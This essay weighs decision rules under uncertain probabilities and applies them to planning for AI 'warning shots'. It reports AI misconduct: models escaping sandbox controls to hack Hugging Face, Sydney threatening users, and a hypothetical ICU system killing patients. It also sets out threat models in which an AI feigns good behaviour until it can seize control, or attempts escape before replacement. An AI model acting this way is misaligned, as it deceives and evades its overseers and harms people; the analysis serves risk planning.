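The permissive rule allows any option that is best at some probability in the range. Preparing is best only above 30%, and the range extends to both sides of that value, so the team may prepare or not. The rule therefore doesn't help planners choose when the range crosses the break-even value, which is why they needed a decision rule.

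Another rule uses regret, which is how much worse an option does than the best available option would have done. Under minimax regret, a planner chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The team's regret is 3 months if they prepare and no warning shot comes, and 7 months if they don't prepare and one does, so under this rule they should prepare. They should still prepare if the chance of a warning shot is one in a million, because this version of the rule doesn't use probabilities.

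The team can avoid this by comparing regrets in expected value across the range. The largest regret is then 1.8 for preparing, at 12%, and 4.5 for not preparing, at 75%, so they should still prepare. Using the midpoint of the range, here 43.5%, is simpler and always gives the same answer in a choice between two options like these.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument against ranges uses two bets on a statement H, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

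| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Someone offers you bet A and then, as soon as you have decided, bet B. You know that both are coming, you care only about the money, and your opinion of H won't change in between. If you refuse both, you get nothing, whereas accepting both would have guaranteed you $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person must accept at least one.

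If you have a single probability p for H, you will accept at least one of the bets. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 40%. At least one of them is therefore positive for every value of p. But if your probability is a range from 10% to 80%, bet A could be worth as little as −$5 and bet B as little as −$7.50. If you applied the worst-case rule to each bet separately, you would refuse both, and the permissive rule would also allow you to do this.

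The team could make the same mistake. Suppose they can also spend three months on a different project that will be worth ten months of ordinary work only if no warning shot happens. If the probability of a warning shot is 75%, this project's expected value is −0.5 months. If they apply the worst-case rule to each project separately, they will reject both, although the two together take six months and are certain to be worth ten months of ordinary work.

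Elga considers several ways to defend imprecise probabilities. You could evaluate every bet at the midpoint of your range, but then you would have an exact price for each bet and little reason to object to exact probabilities. You could narrow your range after each choice, so that refusing bet A made you more confident of rain. But then choosing to wear a rain poncho would also have to make you more confident of rain, and your choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather. You could also refuse bet A with a plan to accept bet B. But bet B offers the same gains and losses whether or not anyone offered you bet A first, so Elga sees no reason why someone who cares only about money should stick to the plan.

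The worst-case rule turns out to have a better defence. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that someone who uses it and thinks ahead will take both bets. They can see that if they accept bet A they will also accept bet B, which makes the $5 certain, and that if they refuse bet A they will also refuse bet B and get nothing.

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that the worst-case rule passes this test for people who are certain they will choose rationally, keep the same beliefs about H, and remember their first choice. The permissive rule fails even then, since someone can refuse bet A because H might be very likely and then refuse bet B because H might be very unlikely. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also think that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences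 of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong.

Elga points out that even with foresight, people who follow the worst-case rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose the team can pay 4 units to bet on a fair coin and win 10 if it lands heads, which is worth +1 on average. An informant who knows both the coin's result and whether a warning shot will happen offers to tell them whether the two "match", meaning heads with a warning shot or tails without one. If they match, the chance of heads becomes the same as the chance of a warning shot, 12% to 75%, and the bet could be worth as little as −2.8. If they don't match, the chance of heads becomes 25% to 88%, and the bet could be worth as little as −1.5. The team would refuse the bet after either answer, so they would pay up to 1 unit to avoid hearing it.

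Some altruists still use imprecise probabilities to argue that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one action to another, because so many possible consequences have not occurred to anyone. A July 2026 forum post, which shares Elga's paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* and has the same title, uses Elga's conclusion to reject this argument. That conclusion is about perfectly rational people, so a real team can still use a range to record how far its members disagree. But the team should apply its decision rule to the whole year's plan instead of to one project at a time.

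### Letting the stakes set the standard

People often act on a hunch when choosing a restaurant but want better evidence before buying a house. Hill (2013) turns this habit into a rule in *Confidence and decision*. The more important a decision is, the more confidence people need in a probability before using it.

The planner starts with several probability ranges, each inside the next. Hill compares them to the opinions of a scientific community. The leading scientists might all agree that a probability is between 35% and 45%, while all the full professors agree only that it is between 25% and 60%, and the whole community only that it is between 12% and 75%. The range a larger group agrees on is wider, but the planner can have more confidence in it. The planner then decides how much confidence the stakes require, takes the corresponding range, and applies a rule for ranges, such as the worst-case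 rule.

If the team treats three months of its time as a small stake, it can use the narrowest of these three ranges. Preparing is then worth at least +0.5, so the team should prepare. An organisation deciding whether ten such teams should all do the same, for ten times the return, might use the widest range. The worst case is then a loss of 18 months, so the organisation shouldn't go ahead.

Climate scientists already publish estimates in a form that suits this rule. Hill cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The panel has high confidence that the warming is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. Someone choosing trees for a park could reasonably rely on the 5°C limit, while an engineer designing a dam might want to allow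 for more.

This rule also lets an organisation's researchers supply the ranges while its director decides how cautious to be. If researchers have to give a single best guess, those who want the organisation to be careful may be tempted to adjust the probability itself.

Under this rule, whether a large programme is approved can depend on how the requests are divided. The organisation in the example would refuse to fund ten teams at once, but might approve each of them separately because every request is small, and so spend the thirty months anyway. The rule is also hard to apply to existential risk, where almost every decision can seem important enough to call for the widest range. If the planner combines that range with the worst-case rule and treats doing nothing as worth zero, few programmes will pass.

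### Looking for an option that is good enough

Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision-making for problems where the evidence is too poor to support reliable probabilities. The method uses computer models to test policies against many plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a 2000 study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of both under 1,611 sets of assumptions, looking for the policy with low regret across those futures. The combination did better than the tax alone if there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and a moderate chance that new technology would become cheaper or better understood as more people used it.

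These analysts tend to favour a decision rule called robust satisficing. Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A planner using robust satisficing chooses the option that is good enough across the widest range of plausible futures or probabilities.

In the example, the decision depends on what the team considers good enough. If they want an expected gain of at least one month, they should prepare, because preparing meets that standard at any probability from 40% to 75%, which is 56% of the range, and not preparing never meets it. If they only want to avoid an expected loss of more than a month, they shouldn't prepare, because not preparing meets that standard across the whole range, while preparing meets it only from 20% upwards, which is 87% of the range.

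Mogensen and Thorstad raise two difficulties for the rule. Analysts adopt it because they don't trust probabilities, but measuring how much of a range an option covers may bring probabilities back unnoticed. Someone who counts every part of the range from 12% to 75% equally seems to be treating every value in it as equally likely. That gives them a single probability, the average of 43.5%, so they could calculate the expected value instead, which is +1.35.

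The answer also depends on how the team measures the range. Preparing gains at least a month over 56% of the range when it is measured in percentages. When it is measured in odds, where 75% is 3 to 1 and 12% is about 0.14 to 1, the same part of the range makes up 81% of it. Chandler describes a similar problem for single probabilities. A person with no opinion about a quantity also has no opinion about its reciprocal, but spreading their belief evenly over one makes it uneven over the other.

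Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that treating the measure as a probability makes sense only if exactly one value in the range is right and the planner doesn't know which. Some philosophers think that when the evidence is vague, the right response is the whole range, and no single value in it is correct. On that view, the share of the range that an option covers isn't the probability of anything. But Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that the analysts often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct value exists. The reply also fails when a planner counts possible futures instead of probabilities, since exactly one of those futures will happen.

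Another difficulty is explaining why a planner should settle for good enough when they could choose the option that is best over the largest part of the range, a rule Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Preparing is better at probabilities above 30%, which make up 71% of the range, so under this rule the team should prepare.

Mogensen and Thorstad answer by treating each probability in the range as a voter. Starr's rule is like an ordinary election in which people vote only for their favourite, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose the team draws up three slightly different versions of the preparation. One is best from 30% to 45%, one from 45% to 60%, and one from 60% to 75%. Each is the favourite over 24% of the range, while not preparing is the favourite over 29%, so not preparing wins. The team would decide not to prepare because it had split the preparation into several versions.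 Robust satisficing is like approval voting, where people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so similar options don't take votes from one another.

This defence works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. Analysts at RAND usually define it by regret, which depends on the other options available, so adding a new option can change which of the old ones pass. They prefer regret partly because decision makers don't want to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad favour a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. Climate change that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but no option would then involve any regret. They also accept that voting methods with no "good enough" standard might turn out to be better than approval voting.

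There is little evidence that robust satisficing leads to better long-term decisions, since the methods are only a few decades old and the decisions concern the distant future. Thorstad has since argued that robust decision-making is best understood as a practical procedure for institutions, not as a theory of what makes a decision right. For example, people planning London's flood defences up to 2100 can't reliably predict from climate models how high the Thames will rise, but they can test different wall heights against many possible futures and look for new designs when none does well. On this view, a planner can use robust methods to find and improve options while still believing that the right choice is the one with the highest expected value. This is probably the most useful way to combine robust methods with expected value. It would be harder to justify rejecting a programme with a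 clearly higher expected value only because it fell just short of an arbitrary standard at one end of the range.

### What each rule recommends in the example

The table shows how many expected months of work the team loses by making the wrong choice. It loses up to 1.8 months if it prepares when the right probability is below 30%, and up to 4.5 months if it doesn't prepare when the right probability is above 30%.

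| Rule | Choice | Cost if the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the best guess of 40% | Prepare | Up to 1.8 |
| Shrinking halfway to a prior of 10% | Don't prepare | 1 if 40% was right, and up to 4.5 |
| Worst case over the whole range | Don't prepare, unless a warning shot would harm an unprepared team | Up to 4.5, or up to 1.8 if they prepare |
| Permissive rule | Either | Up to 1.8 for preparing and 4.5 for not preparing |
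| Minimax regret | Prepare | Up to 1.8 |
| Stakes set the range | Prepare if one team is deciding for itself, but not if ten teams would have to do it | Up to 1.8 for one team, and up to 45 for ten |
| Robust satisficing | Prepare if "good enough" means gaining a month, but not if it means losing no more than a month | Up to 1.8 for preparing and 4.5 for not preparing |

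## Planning without assuming that a warning shot will or will not come

The team in the last example took two estimates seriously, Bensinger's 12% and a forecaster's 75%. It should first check whether the two people were estimating the same thing. It could then pick a decision rule and apply it to the range from 12% to 75%, or look for a plan that works tolerably well whether or not a warning shot comes.

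### What counts as a warning shot

Bensinger meant mass destruction that people widely blame on AI, while the forecaster set no threshold for deaths. An EA Forum essay that urges people to prepare for warning shots defines them more broadly, as any public display of misalignment short of an existential catastrophe. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its developers or users didn't want, even if it hurts no one. An AI that tricked a chief executive into handing over the company's money would qualify.

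In July 2026, an event met the broad definition of a warning shot but fell far short of Bensinger's, which no event has met yet. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because at least one warning shot has already happened under the broad definition, planners who use it need estimates of how serious later ones will be.

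McCaslin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by writing separate questions for different kinds of event, including AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life, AI systems seeking power, and AI causing large-scale deaths that are followed by an ineffective response. There is little reason to expect these three events to be equally likely.

Some definitions require a warning shot to succeed. A LessWrong post calls a warning shot "convincing" only if more than half of policy-makers want to stop AI development afterwards. Under that definition, it makes no sense to ask whether a convincing warning shot would change policy-makers' minds.

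Critics think everyday uses of "warning shot" are circular in the same way. People who say they will take AI risk seriously after a warning shot may mean only that they will believe in the danger once something convinces them. Because a near miss does little harm, some people will see it as a narrow escape and others as proof that the danger was exaggerated. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened some of its users. It had no way of carrying out the threats, so many people found them funny, and Microsoft patched the behaviour.

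People disagreed about the Hugging Face break-in too. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Soares, who wanted the world to treat it as a warning shot and stop making AI systems smarter. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that the real lesson was about self-serving hype, which pushes regulators toward the wrong fixes. A planner can avoid circular reasoning by describing an event in terms that Soares and Klonick would both accept, then estimating separately how people would react to it.

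### Whether one will come in time

Early writers on AI safety, especially Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, tended to expect no useful warning. If a capable AI system has a goal its developers would object to, behaving well while they can still switch it off serves that goal, because a failed attempt to resist them could get it shut down. If its abilities then grow quickly, the situation could go directly from apparently fine to hopeless.

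An AI system that would deceive people to take over the world might also deceive them for smaller gains, and people would discover some of those deceptions. Defenders of the early view reply that the victims would retaliate, and that a system able to foresee this would avoid the smaller deceptions.

A warning shot can also come too late to help. There may be a point after which nobody can prevent a catastrophe, and people may pass it without noticing. The LessWrong post describes a researcher who said it would take an AI seizing control of a data centre to change their mind, by which time it would probably be too late. Very fast progress would make this problem worse. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. This would leave less time to adapt and make it far more urgent to prepare, for example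 by keeping emergency plans for mass job losses, international instability and loss of control.

One reason to expect warning shots is that companies frequently retrain and replace their AI models. A model that expects its developers to replace it before it is strong enough to take over has a reason to try early, and an early attempt is more likely to fail where people can see it. But a model confident of passing its goals on to its successors could wait. Models also have very uneven abilities, so one might be excellent at breaking into computers but bad at judging whether it will get caught. And if progress slows or stalls, flawed systems will be in use for longer and have more chances to fail in public.

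The two arguments are mostly about different systems, so they could both be right. Clumsy models might produce a long series of alarming failures, while the first model capable of taking over gives no sign of its intentions. Warning shots would then be common, and people might be used to them by the time that model appeared.

### Whether it would change anything

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares based his pessimism on governments' failure to restrict dangerous virus research after COVID-19. He considered the reply that AI might need only modest government action, but said he didn't really understand this view. He had some sympathy with a second reply, that officials listen to senior advisers and the people worried about biological risk had been advising governments for only a few years. But he asked why such advisers would be so much more effective in 2041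 than in 2021.

One reader replied that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major reform. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, won the power to negotiate drug prices partly because of an eight-year, $100 million campaign. By that standard, Soares was judging the pandemic campaigns too soon, but the same timescale is a problem for anyone who plans to start campaigning after an AI disaster. Another reader listed things that make governments more likely to act, such as a sudden harm, a danger to the decision-makers themselves, influential advisers, and a response that already exists. Campaigners can work on the advisers and the response before a disaster happens.

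Fear of a disaster may also fail to slow AI companies down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to analyse a race to build AGI in which a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. Each developer compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. If a warning shot convinces developers that a disaster would be worse than they thought, both payoffs fall by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

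A warning shot could speed up the race if each developer thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose a company puts the chance of a disaster at 10% if it wins the race and 20% if its rival wins. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100 units, winning reduces the expected loss by 10 units. If a warning shot convinces the company that the loss would be 200 units, winning reduces the expected loss by 20, so the company has more reason to hurry. In this model, a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough to bring in outside rules, such as making developers liable for harm or requiring the winner to share its profits.

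Governments may also respond to a warning shot by racing. The essay *Warning shots* gives the example of Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Most Americans had vaguely known about Soviet bombs and missiles without being very alarmed, but Sputnik frightened the public, even though an American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Within a year Congress was putting billions of dollars into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was triple its level before the launch. An AI disaster could similarly strengthen those who want their own country to build superintelligence first.

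Many alarming events lead to nothing. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. AI did about three-quarters of the work. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that few people in AI policy reacted, although the attack did much more damage than the July break-in at Hugging Face. It suggests that the Hugging Face break-in got more attention partly because OpenAI announced it and stressed its importance, while little-known security firms reported the Mexican attack.

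### Eight conditions and an AI-caused pandemic

A LessWrong analysis lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot and applies them to several kinds of disaster, including a pandemic that someone causes with the help of AI.

| Condition | What it requires | An AI-caused pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Plausible, since AI already lets more people work on dangerous pathogens |
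| Timely | There is still time for prevention | Doubtful, since a severe pandemic could absorb governments' attention while AI development continued |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Yes |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Yes |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what people thought plausible | Yes |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Unlikely |
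| Backlash | People turn against AI development | Unlikely, since AI would probably help to fight the pandemic |
| Available response | A suitable policy is ready and has well-placed supporters | Depends mainly on preparation |

Attribution is difficult because scientists often can't establish where a pandemic began. They still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 and have never settled where the 1918 influenza started. A pathogen might also carry no sign that AI helped design it. An AI company's records could show that AI was involved, but only if the company had kept the relevant conversations, recognised them, and was willing to hand them over. A careful attacker could divide the work between several accounts, or use a freely available model that nobody monitors.

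A cyberattack on infrastructure would be easier to connect to AI, but people outside the security field may not notice it unless it disrupts their lives. In 2015 attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression abroad. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage but led to panic buying and queues at petrol stations, and the White House got involved. Even if an AI-assisted attack had that much effect, the most likely reaction would be to spend more on AI for defence.

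The analysis concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response, so people should act now. Its standard for "appropriate" is high. Its writers want an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, and they regard measures that only make society more resilient as a distraction from prevention. A planner who would be satisfied with better safety testing or stronger pandemic defences can be more optimistic.

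### Why people prepare for an uncertain response

The EA Forum essay on preparation acknowledges that a warning shot could easily lead to a bad response, but argues that this is a reason to prepare. Preparation would add little if a good response were certain, but people who prepare might be able to influence a response that could go either way.

Uncertainty about whether a warning shot will come justifies preparing only if preparation can influence what governments do. The evidence that it can is only indirect. After a crisis, governments often adopt policies that are already available and look easy to carry out, so having one ready probably helps.

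Planning ahead may also lead to fairer decisions. Before a disaster, companies and countries don't know who will be to blame, so they have less reason to argue for rules that protect themselves. Some people have already said roughly what would change their minds. Amodei, for example, has written that much stronger action may eventually be necessary, but that this would depend on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". A planner could ask him now exactly what evidence would count.

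Some campaigners object that hoping for a disaster is callous, and say the best preparation is to explain the danger to the public now. People who already knew how an AI system could cause a disaster would be more likely to recognise one. Suppose an AI system that runs equipment in intensive care units kills thousands of patients because it has concluded that this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have made up their minds or lost interest.

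Others expect accidents to be more useful to engineers than to campaigners. Investigators of plane crashes find details that nobody would have thought of in advance, and manufacturers use them to make aircraft safer. On this view, it is more important to decide who will investigate an AI accident and which records companies must keep than to prepare a speech.

### Comparing three plans

A group that relies on a warning shot wastes the time before it comes, and if it has only waited, it may have no proposals ready when ministers ask for them. If the group instead rules out a warning shot and one happens, it leaves the response to whoever has proposals ready, which might be an AI company or a defence ministry.

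Suppose a group is considering three plans. Under the waiting plan, it saves nearly all its effort for the aftermath of a warning shot. Under the ignoring plan, it does only work that is useful without one, such as training officials. Under the branching plan, it mostly does ordinary work, but keeps a small emergency package ready and switches to it if a warning shot happens. The payoffs below are invented.

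| Plan | With a warning shot | Without one | Expected value at 12% | At 40% | At 75% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 10 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Ignoring | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Branching | 8 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 2 |

If p is the probability of a warning shot, the waiting plan is worth 10p, the ignoring plan is worth 5, and the branching plan is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. Branching is better than ignoring if 4 + 4p is more than 5, so if p is above 25%. It is better than waiting if 4 + 4p is more than 10p, so if p is below about 67%. Branching is therefore the best of the three plans between those values, and it is also the choice under minimax regret.

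The group gives up a little for this protection. Branching does about 0.5 units worse than ignoring warning shots if Bensinger's 12% is right, and 0.5 units worse than waiting if the forecaster's 75% is right. But if the group trusted the 75% and waited, and 12% was right, it would do 3.8 units worse than if it had ignored warning shots.

A group can't get the branching plan's results by dividing its time between the other two plans. If it spent 40% of its time on the waiting plan and 60% on the ignoring plan, and results were proportional to time, it would get 7 units with a warning shot and 3 without. Its expected value would be 3 + 4p, which is never higher than that of the better specialised plan. The branching plan yields one more unit than this split whether or not a warning shot comes, but it requires work that is useful in both cases, such as a briefing that officials can learn from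 this year and use again in an emergency. If there is no such work, a planner who wants the highest expected value should choose between waiting and ignoring.

### Assumption-Based Planning

While helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead, RAND analysts developed a method for finding the assumptions that could ruin a plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that planners had usually extended current trends to a single most likely future, which became much less reliable when the Cold War ended. With the new method, planners start from an existing plan and look for ways it could fail. Dewar's later book of the same title illustrates the method with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio.

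The planners begin by listing the plan's assumptions, which are the statements about the future that it depends on. The dinner plan assumes that both people are free on Friday, a table is available and the weather is good. It may also assume that the guest likes seafood, although the host has never thought about it. Outsiders can often spot hidden assumptions like this when shown the list and asked what is missing.

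The planners then look for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change of plan, and vulnerable if something that could plausibly happen within the planning period would make it false. For a dinner for two on Friday, the assumption that the guest is free is load-bearing. It is very vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but much less so if it is for a spouse's birthday.

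For each of these assumptions, the planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption is failing. For example, if Friday morning's forecast is for evening rain, the host should think about moving indoors. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard for other people to fake.

A shaping action is an attempt to make an assumption come true, or to make it fail if the planners would prefer that. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail. If the host's car is unreliable, taking it to a garage is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's car if it breaks down is a hedging action. To find hedging actions, the planners pretend that the assumption has failed, imagine the resulting world in some detail, and ask what they could do now to prepare for it. Once they know which assumptions are vulnerable, they can work on signposts, shaping actions and hedging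 actions in any order.

In late 2000, Dewar and colleagues told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was surprised, but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before that work was finished, so the company was only partly prepared, but it was less surprised than it would have been.

Stories like this don't show that the method leads to better results. Dewar admits that it is hard to count the surprises the method has prevented. The 1993 report judges it by whether planners find it useful, but planners can find a method useful without making better plans. The method also depends on planners' imagination, because they can't monitor an assumption that nobody has noticed.

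### The method applied to a small policy group

A hypothetical group of five people has a two-year plan to get an AI safety bill through parliament. The table shows four of the plan's load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions. All the entries are invented.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI disaster will take over the political agenda | A government agency blames an AI system for deaths or for a power cut lasting more than a day | Support better testing and containment | Keep a three-page emergency proposal and a list of experts |
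| Parliament can still influence AI development in two years | An independent evaluator reports that a company's AI can run its research without people | Press for the most urgent clauses to come first | Draft a version that a regulator could adopt under existing law |
| The present minister will stay in office | News of an election or a reshuffle | None | Brief civil servants and the opposition |
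| If there is a disaster, the public will connect it with AI | Early news reports blame something else | Explain likely kinds of AI failure to journalists now | Write proposals that also make sense as rules on cybersecurity or public health |

The last assumption, like the one about seafood, is easy to make without noticing. A group could write an emergency proposal without considering whether people would think the emergency had been about AI.

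Five people can do very little to prevent an AI disaster, so most of their effort on the first assumption should go into hedging. They should also decide in advance what they will do when they see the signpost. For example, two named people might stop their other work within a day and spend the next four weeks on the response. Without such a plan, the group may lose its best chance of being heard while its members argue about whether the event is serious enough to act on.

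A group following the waiting plan has a different load-bearing assumption, that a warning shot will come. It is hard to find a signpost for this, because on any day without a disaster the group can tell itself that one may happen tomorrow. The group needs to set a date in advance, such as the end of next year, when it will move most of its staff to other work if no warning shot has come.

### If-then commitments

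An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular action if a particular event happens. Whoever makes it doesn't need to predict when the event will happen. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes the versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted. Each company has set thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model crosses one, the company must add safeguards and hold back the model's release until they're ready.

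These policies treat each hazard separately and mostly cover what happens inside a company. They have no specific trigger for a cyberattack that disables safety measures in a biology laboratory, or for a model that copies itself onto outside computers but then fails to improve itself. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, add that companies set different thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has crossed one. They also expect commercial pressure to override promises that nobody enforces. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals.

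A small group can ask politicians for similar promises. A minister might agree that if independent evaluators catch an AI system copying itself onto outside computers, the government will open an inquiry within a month. The minister could break this promise, but would find it harder to dismiss the event as unimportant.

### Planning for many kinds of AI crisis

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the ones at the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI, because nobody can estimate the likelihoods well. Even an accurate ranking can lead to the wrong preparations. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans didn't account for diseases like COVID-19, which people can spread without having symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to work out which capabilities would be useful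 in many different crises.

They start with a library of scenarios about loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each of these four classes, they choose three features with two possible values each and look for scenarios with every combination. For cyberattacks, the features are whether someone intended the harm, whether many people or only a few have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Requiring every combination makes it harder to fill the library with variations on one event. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once based a list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism.

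A capability consists of an action and a target, such as containing an AI system that people are already using. For each scenario, raters decide whether each capability applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and its harm to other people from 1 to 3. A government can apply any rule it likes to these ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability passes in a scenario if it applies and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for harm. Its overall result is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

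The researchers tested this on 13 of the 65 capabilities they had listed, with no more than two ratings for each. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, under which mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios and containing AI systems already in use passed in 32%. In some scenarios involving loss of control, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. The raters thought governments would usually have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. For now, the researchers suggest two steps that need few resources. Governments could decide which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check that they have working contacts with AI companies, foreign regulators and others whose help they would need.

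Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that these results are only illustrative. The research team did the rating itself and had to guess how well governments would do things that no government has tried. The method also doesn't avoid the problem of probabilities, because it gives every scenario the same weight, so the ranking depends on which scenarios are included. A capability that passes in six of eight scenarios about loss of control, and in no others, scores 75% in a library of those eight but only 21% in a library of 28 that includes them. Robust satisficing has a similar weakness when planners count the futures in which an option does well enough.

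A government can use the method to work out what it should be able to do, but not when to pay for it, so it would also need signposts. The policy group could use a much smaller version of the method. It might write down six very different AI crises and mark which of its preparations would help in each. A list of experts who have agreed to speak to ministers on the day they are asked would help in all six, while a draft law on testing models' hacking abilities might help in only one, so the group should finish the list before it starts on the law.

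## Dividing effort between what can be caused and what can only be awaited

A group that has listed its emergency preparations still has to decide how much of the year to spend on them. Bensinger recommended that people mostly set warning shots aside and work on things they might be able to cause, such as a popular podcast for machine-learning researchers. The argument behind this advice has four premises:

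1. Effort should go where it changes outcomes.
2. Nobody on the planner's side can bring about a warning shot.
3. If a warning shot happens, its effects are hard to steer.
4. People can start some cultural or technical changes now, and these could matter more than a warning shot.

If all four are true, planners should apparently spend most of their effort on changes they can start themselves.

Effort should go where it changes outcomes, and people can change how an event turns out without controlling whether it happens. Paramedics can't control who has a heart attack, but training them is still worthwhile because they can treat the people who do.

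The claim that nobody can bring about a warning shot needs a moral qualification, since a planner could in principle cause a disaster but would be wrong to try. The claim also depends on how "warning shot" is defined. If any public display of misalignment counts, a researcher can deliberately produce a small one by running a safe test in which an AI system deceives its user and publishing the results. Planners can also press for rules that require companies to report failures, so that the public hears about more of them. These measures don't give anyone control over the kind of event Bensinger meant.

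Bensinger argued that a helpful warning shot would, at best, give the last nudge to a world already close to success, while a big change in the culture of machine learning might turn near-certain failure into a real chance. Bensinger gave no past cases to support this difference in size. Such cultural shifts are also rare, so a planner has to multiply the benefit of one by the small chance of causing it.

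### Control over a flood, its damage and the town's readiness

The main objection to the argument is that people can control how they respond to an event they can't control. Suppose a town on a river has a 10% chance of a serious flood in the next ten years. The town can't control the rain, but it has some control over the damage, because it can build a flood wall or ban new houses near the water. It has almost complete control over its readiness, such as whether it owns boats and has practised an evacuation.

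Shachter and Heckerman (2016), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, use a similar division, taken from the statistician Leonard Savage. In this division, people have complete control over their acts and none over the state of the world. Acts and the state of the world together determine the consequences, so people may have some control over the consequences.

Suppose a town has a 10% chance of a flood that would do $50 million of damage, and a $2 million wall would halve the damage. The wall's expected saving is 10% × $25 million, or $2.5 million, so the town should build it, even though the wall won't make rain any less likely. If the chance of a flood were 5%, the town would have the same lack of control over the flood, but the expected saving would be $1.25 million, and the town should spend the money on something else.

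If a warning shot is compared to a flood, the reaction of governments and companies corresponds to the damage, and draft laws and a list of experts correspond to the preparation. The best reply to the objection is that preparation gives people much less control over politics than over water. A wall holds back a river whether or not anyone listens to the engineer, but a draft law has no effect until a minister takes it up. Preparation for an emergency is also wasted if the emergency never comes, while some of the work people can start now will be useful whatever happens.

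Some flood measures are useful even in years without a flood. Davenport, Iowa, chose to clear buildings from its floodplain and keep the land as open space instead of building a floodwall. Unlike a floodwall, a riverside park is useful every summer. The head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) attacked the city for this decision, the political scientist Birkland recounts in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*. Birkland thinks the failure of walls and levees in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina may have partly vindicated Davenport's choice.

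### What control is worth

Decision analysts define the value of control as the most that a person should pay a hypothetical wizard to set an uncertain quantity as well as possible. The value of clairvoyance is the most they should pay to learn the quantity before they choose. The town's expected cost with the wall is $4.5 million, of which $2 million is for construction and $2.5 million is for the remaining damage. With a clairvoyant, the town would build the wall only if a flood was coming, so its expected cost would fall to 10% × $27 million, or $2.7 million. The clairvoyant is therefore worth $1.8 million, and a wizard who could cancel the flood is worth $4.5 million. Of the three, the town can buy only the wall, which makes it $0.5 million better off than doing nothing.

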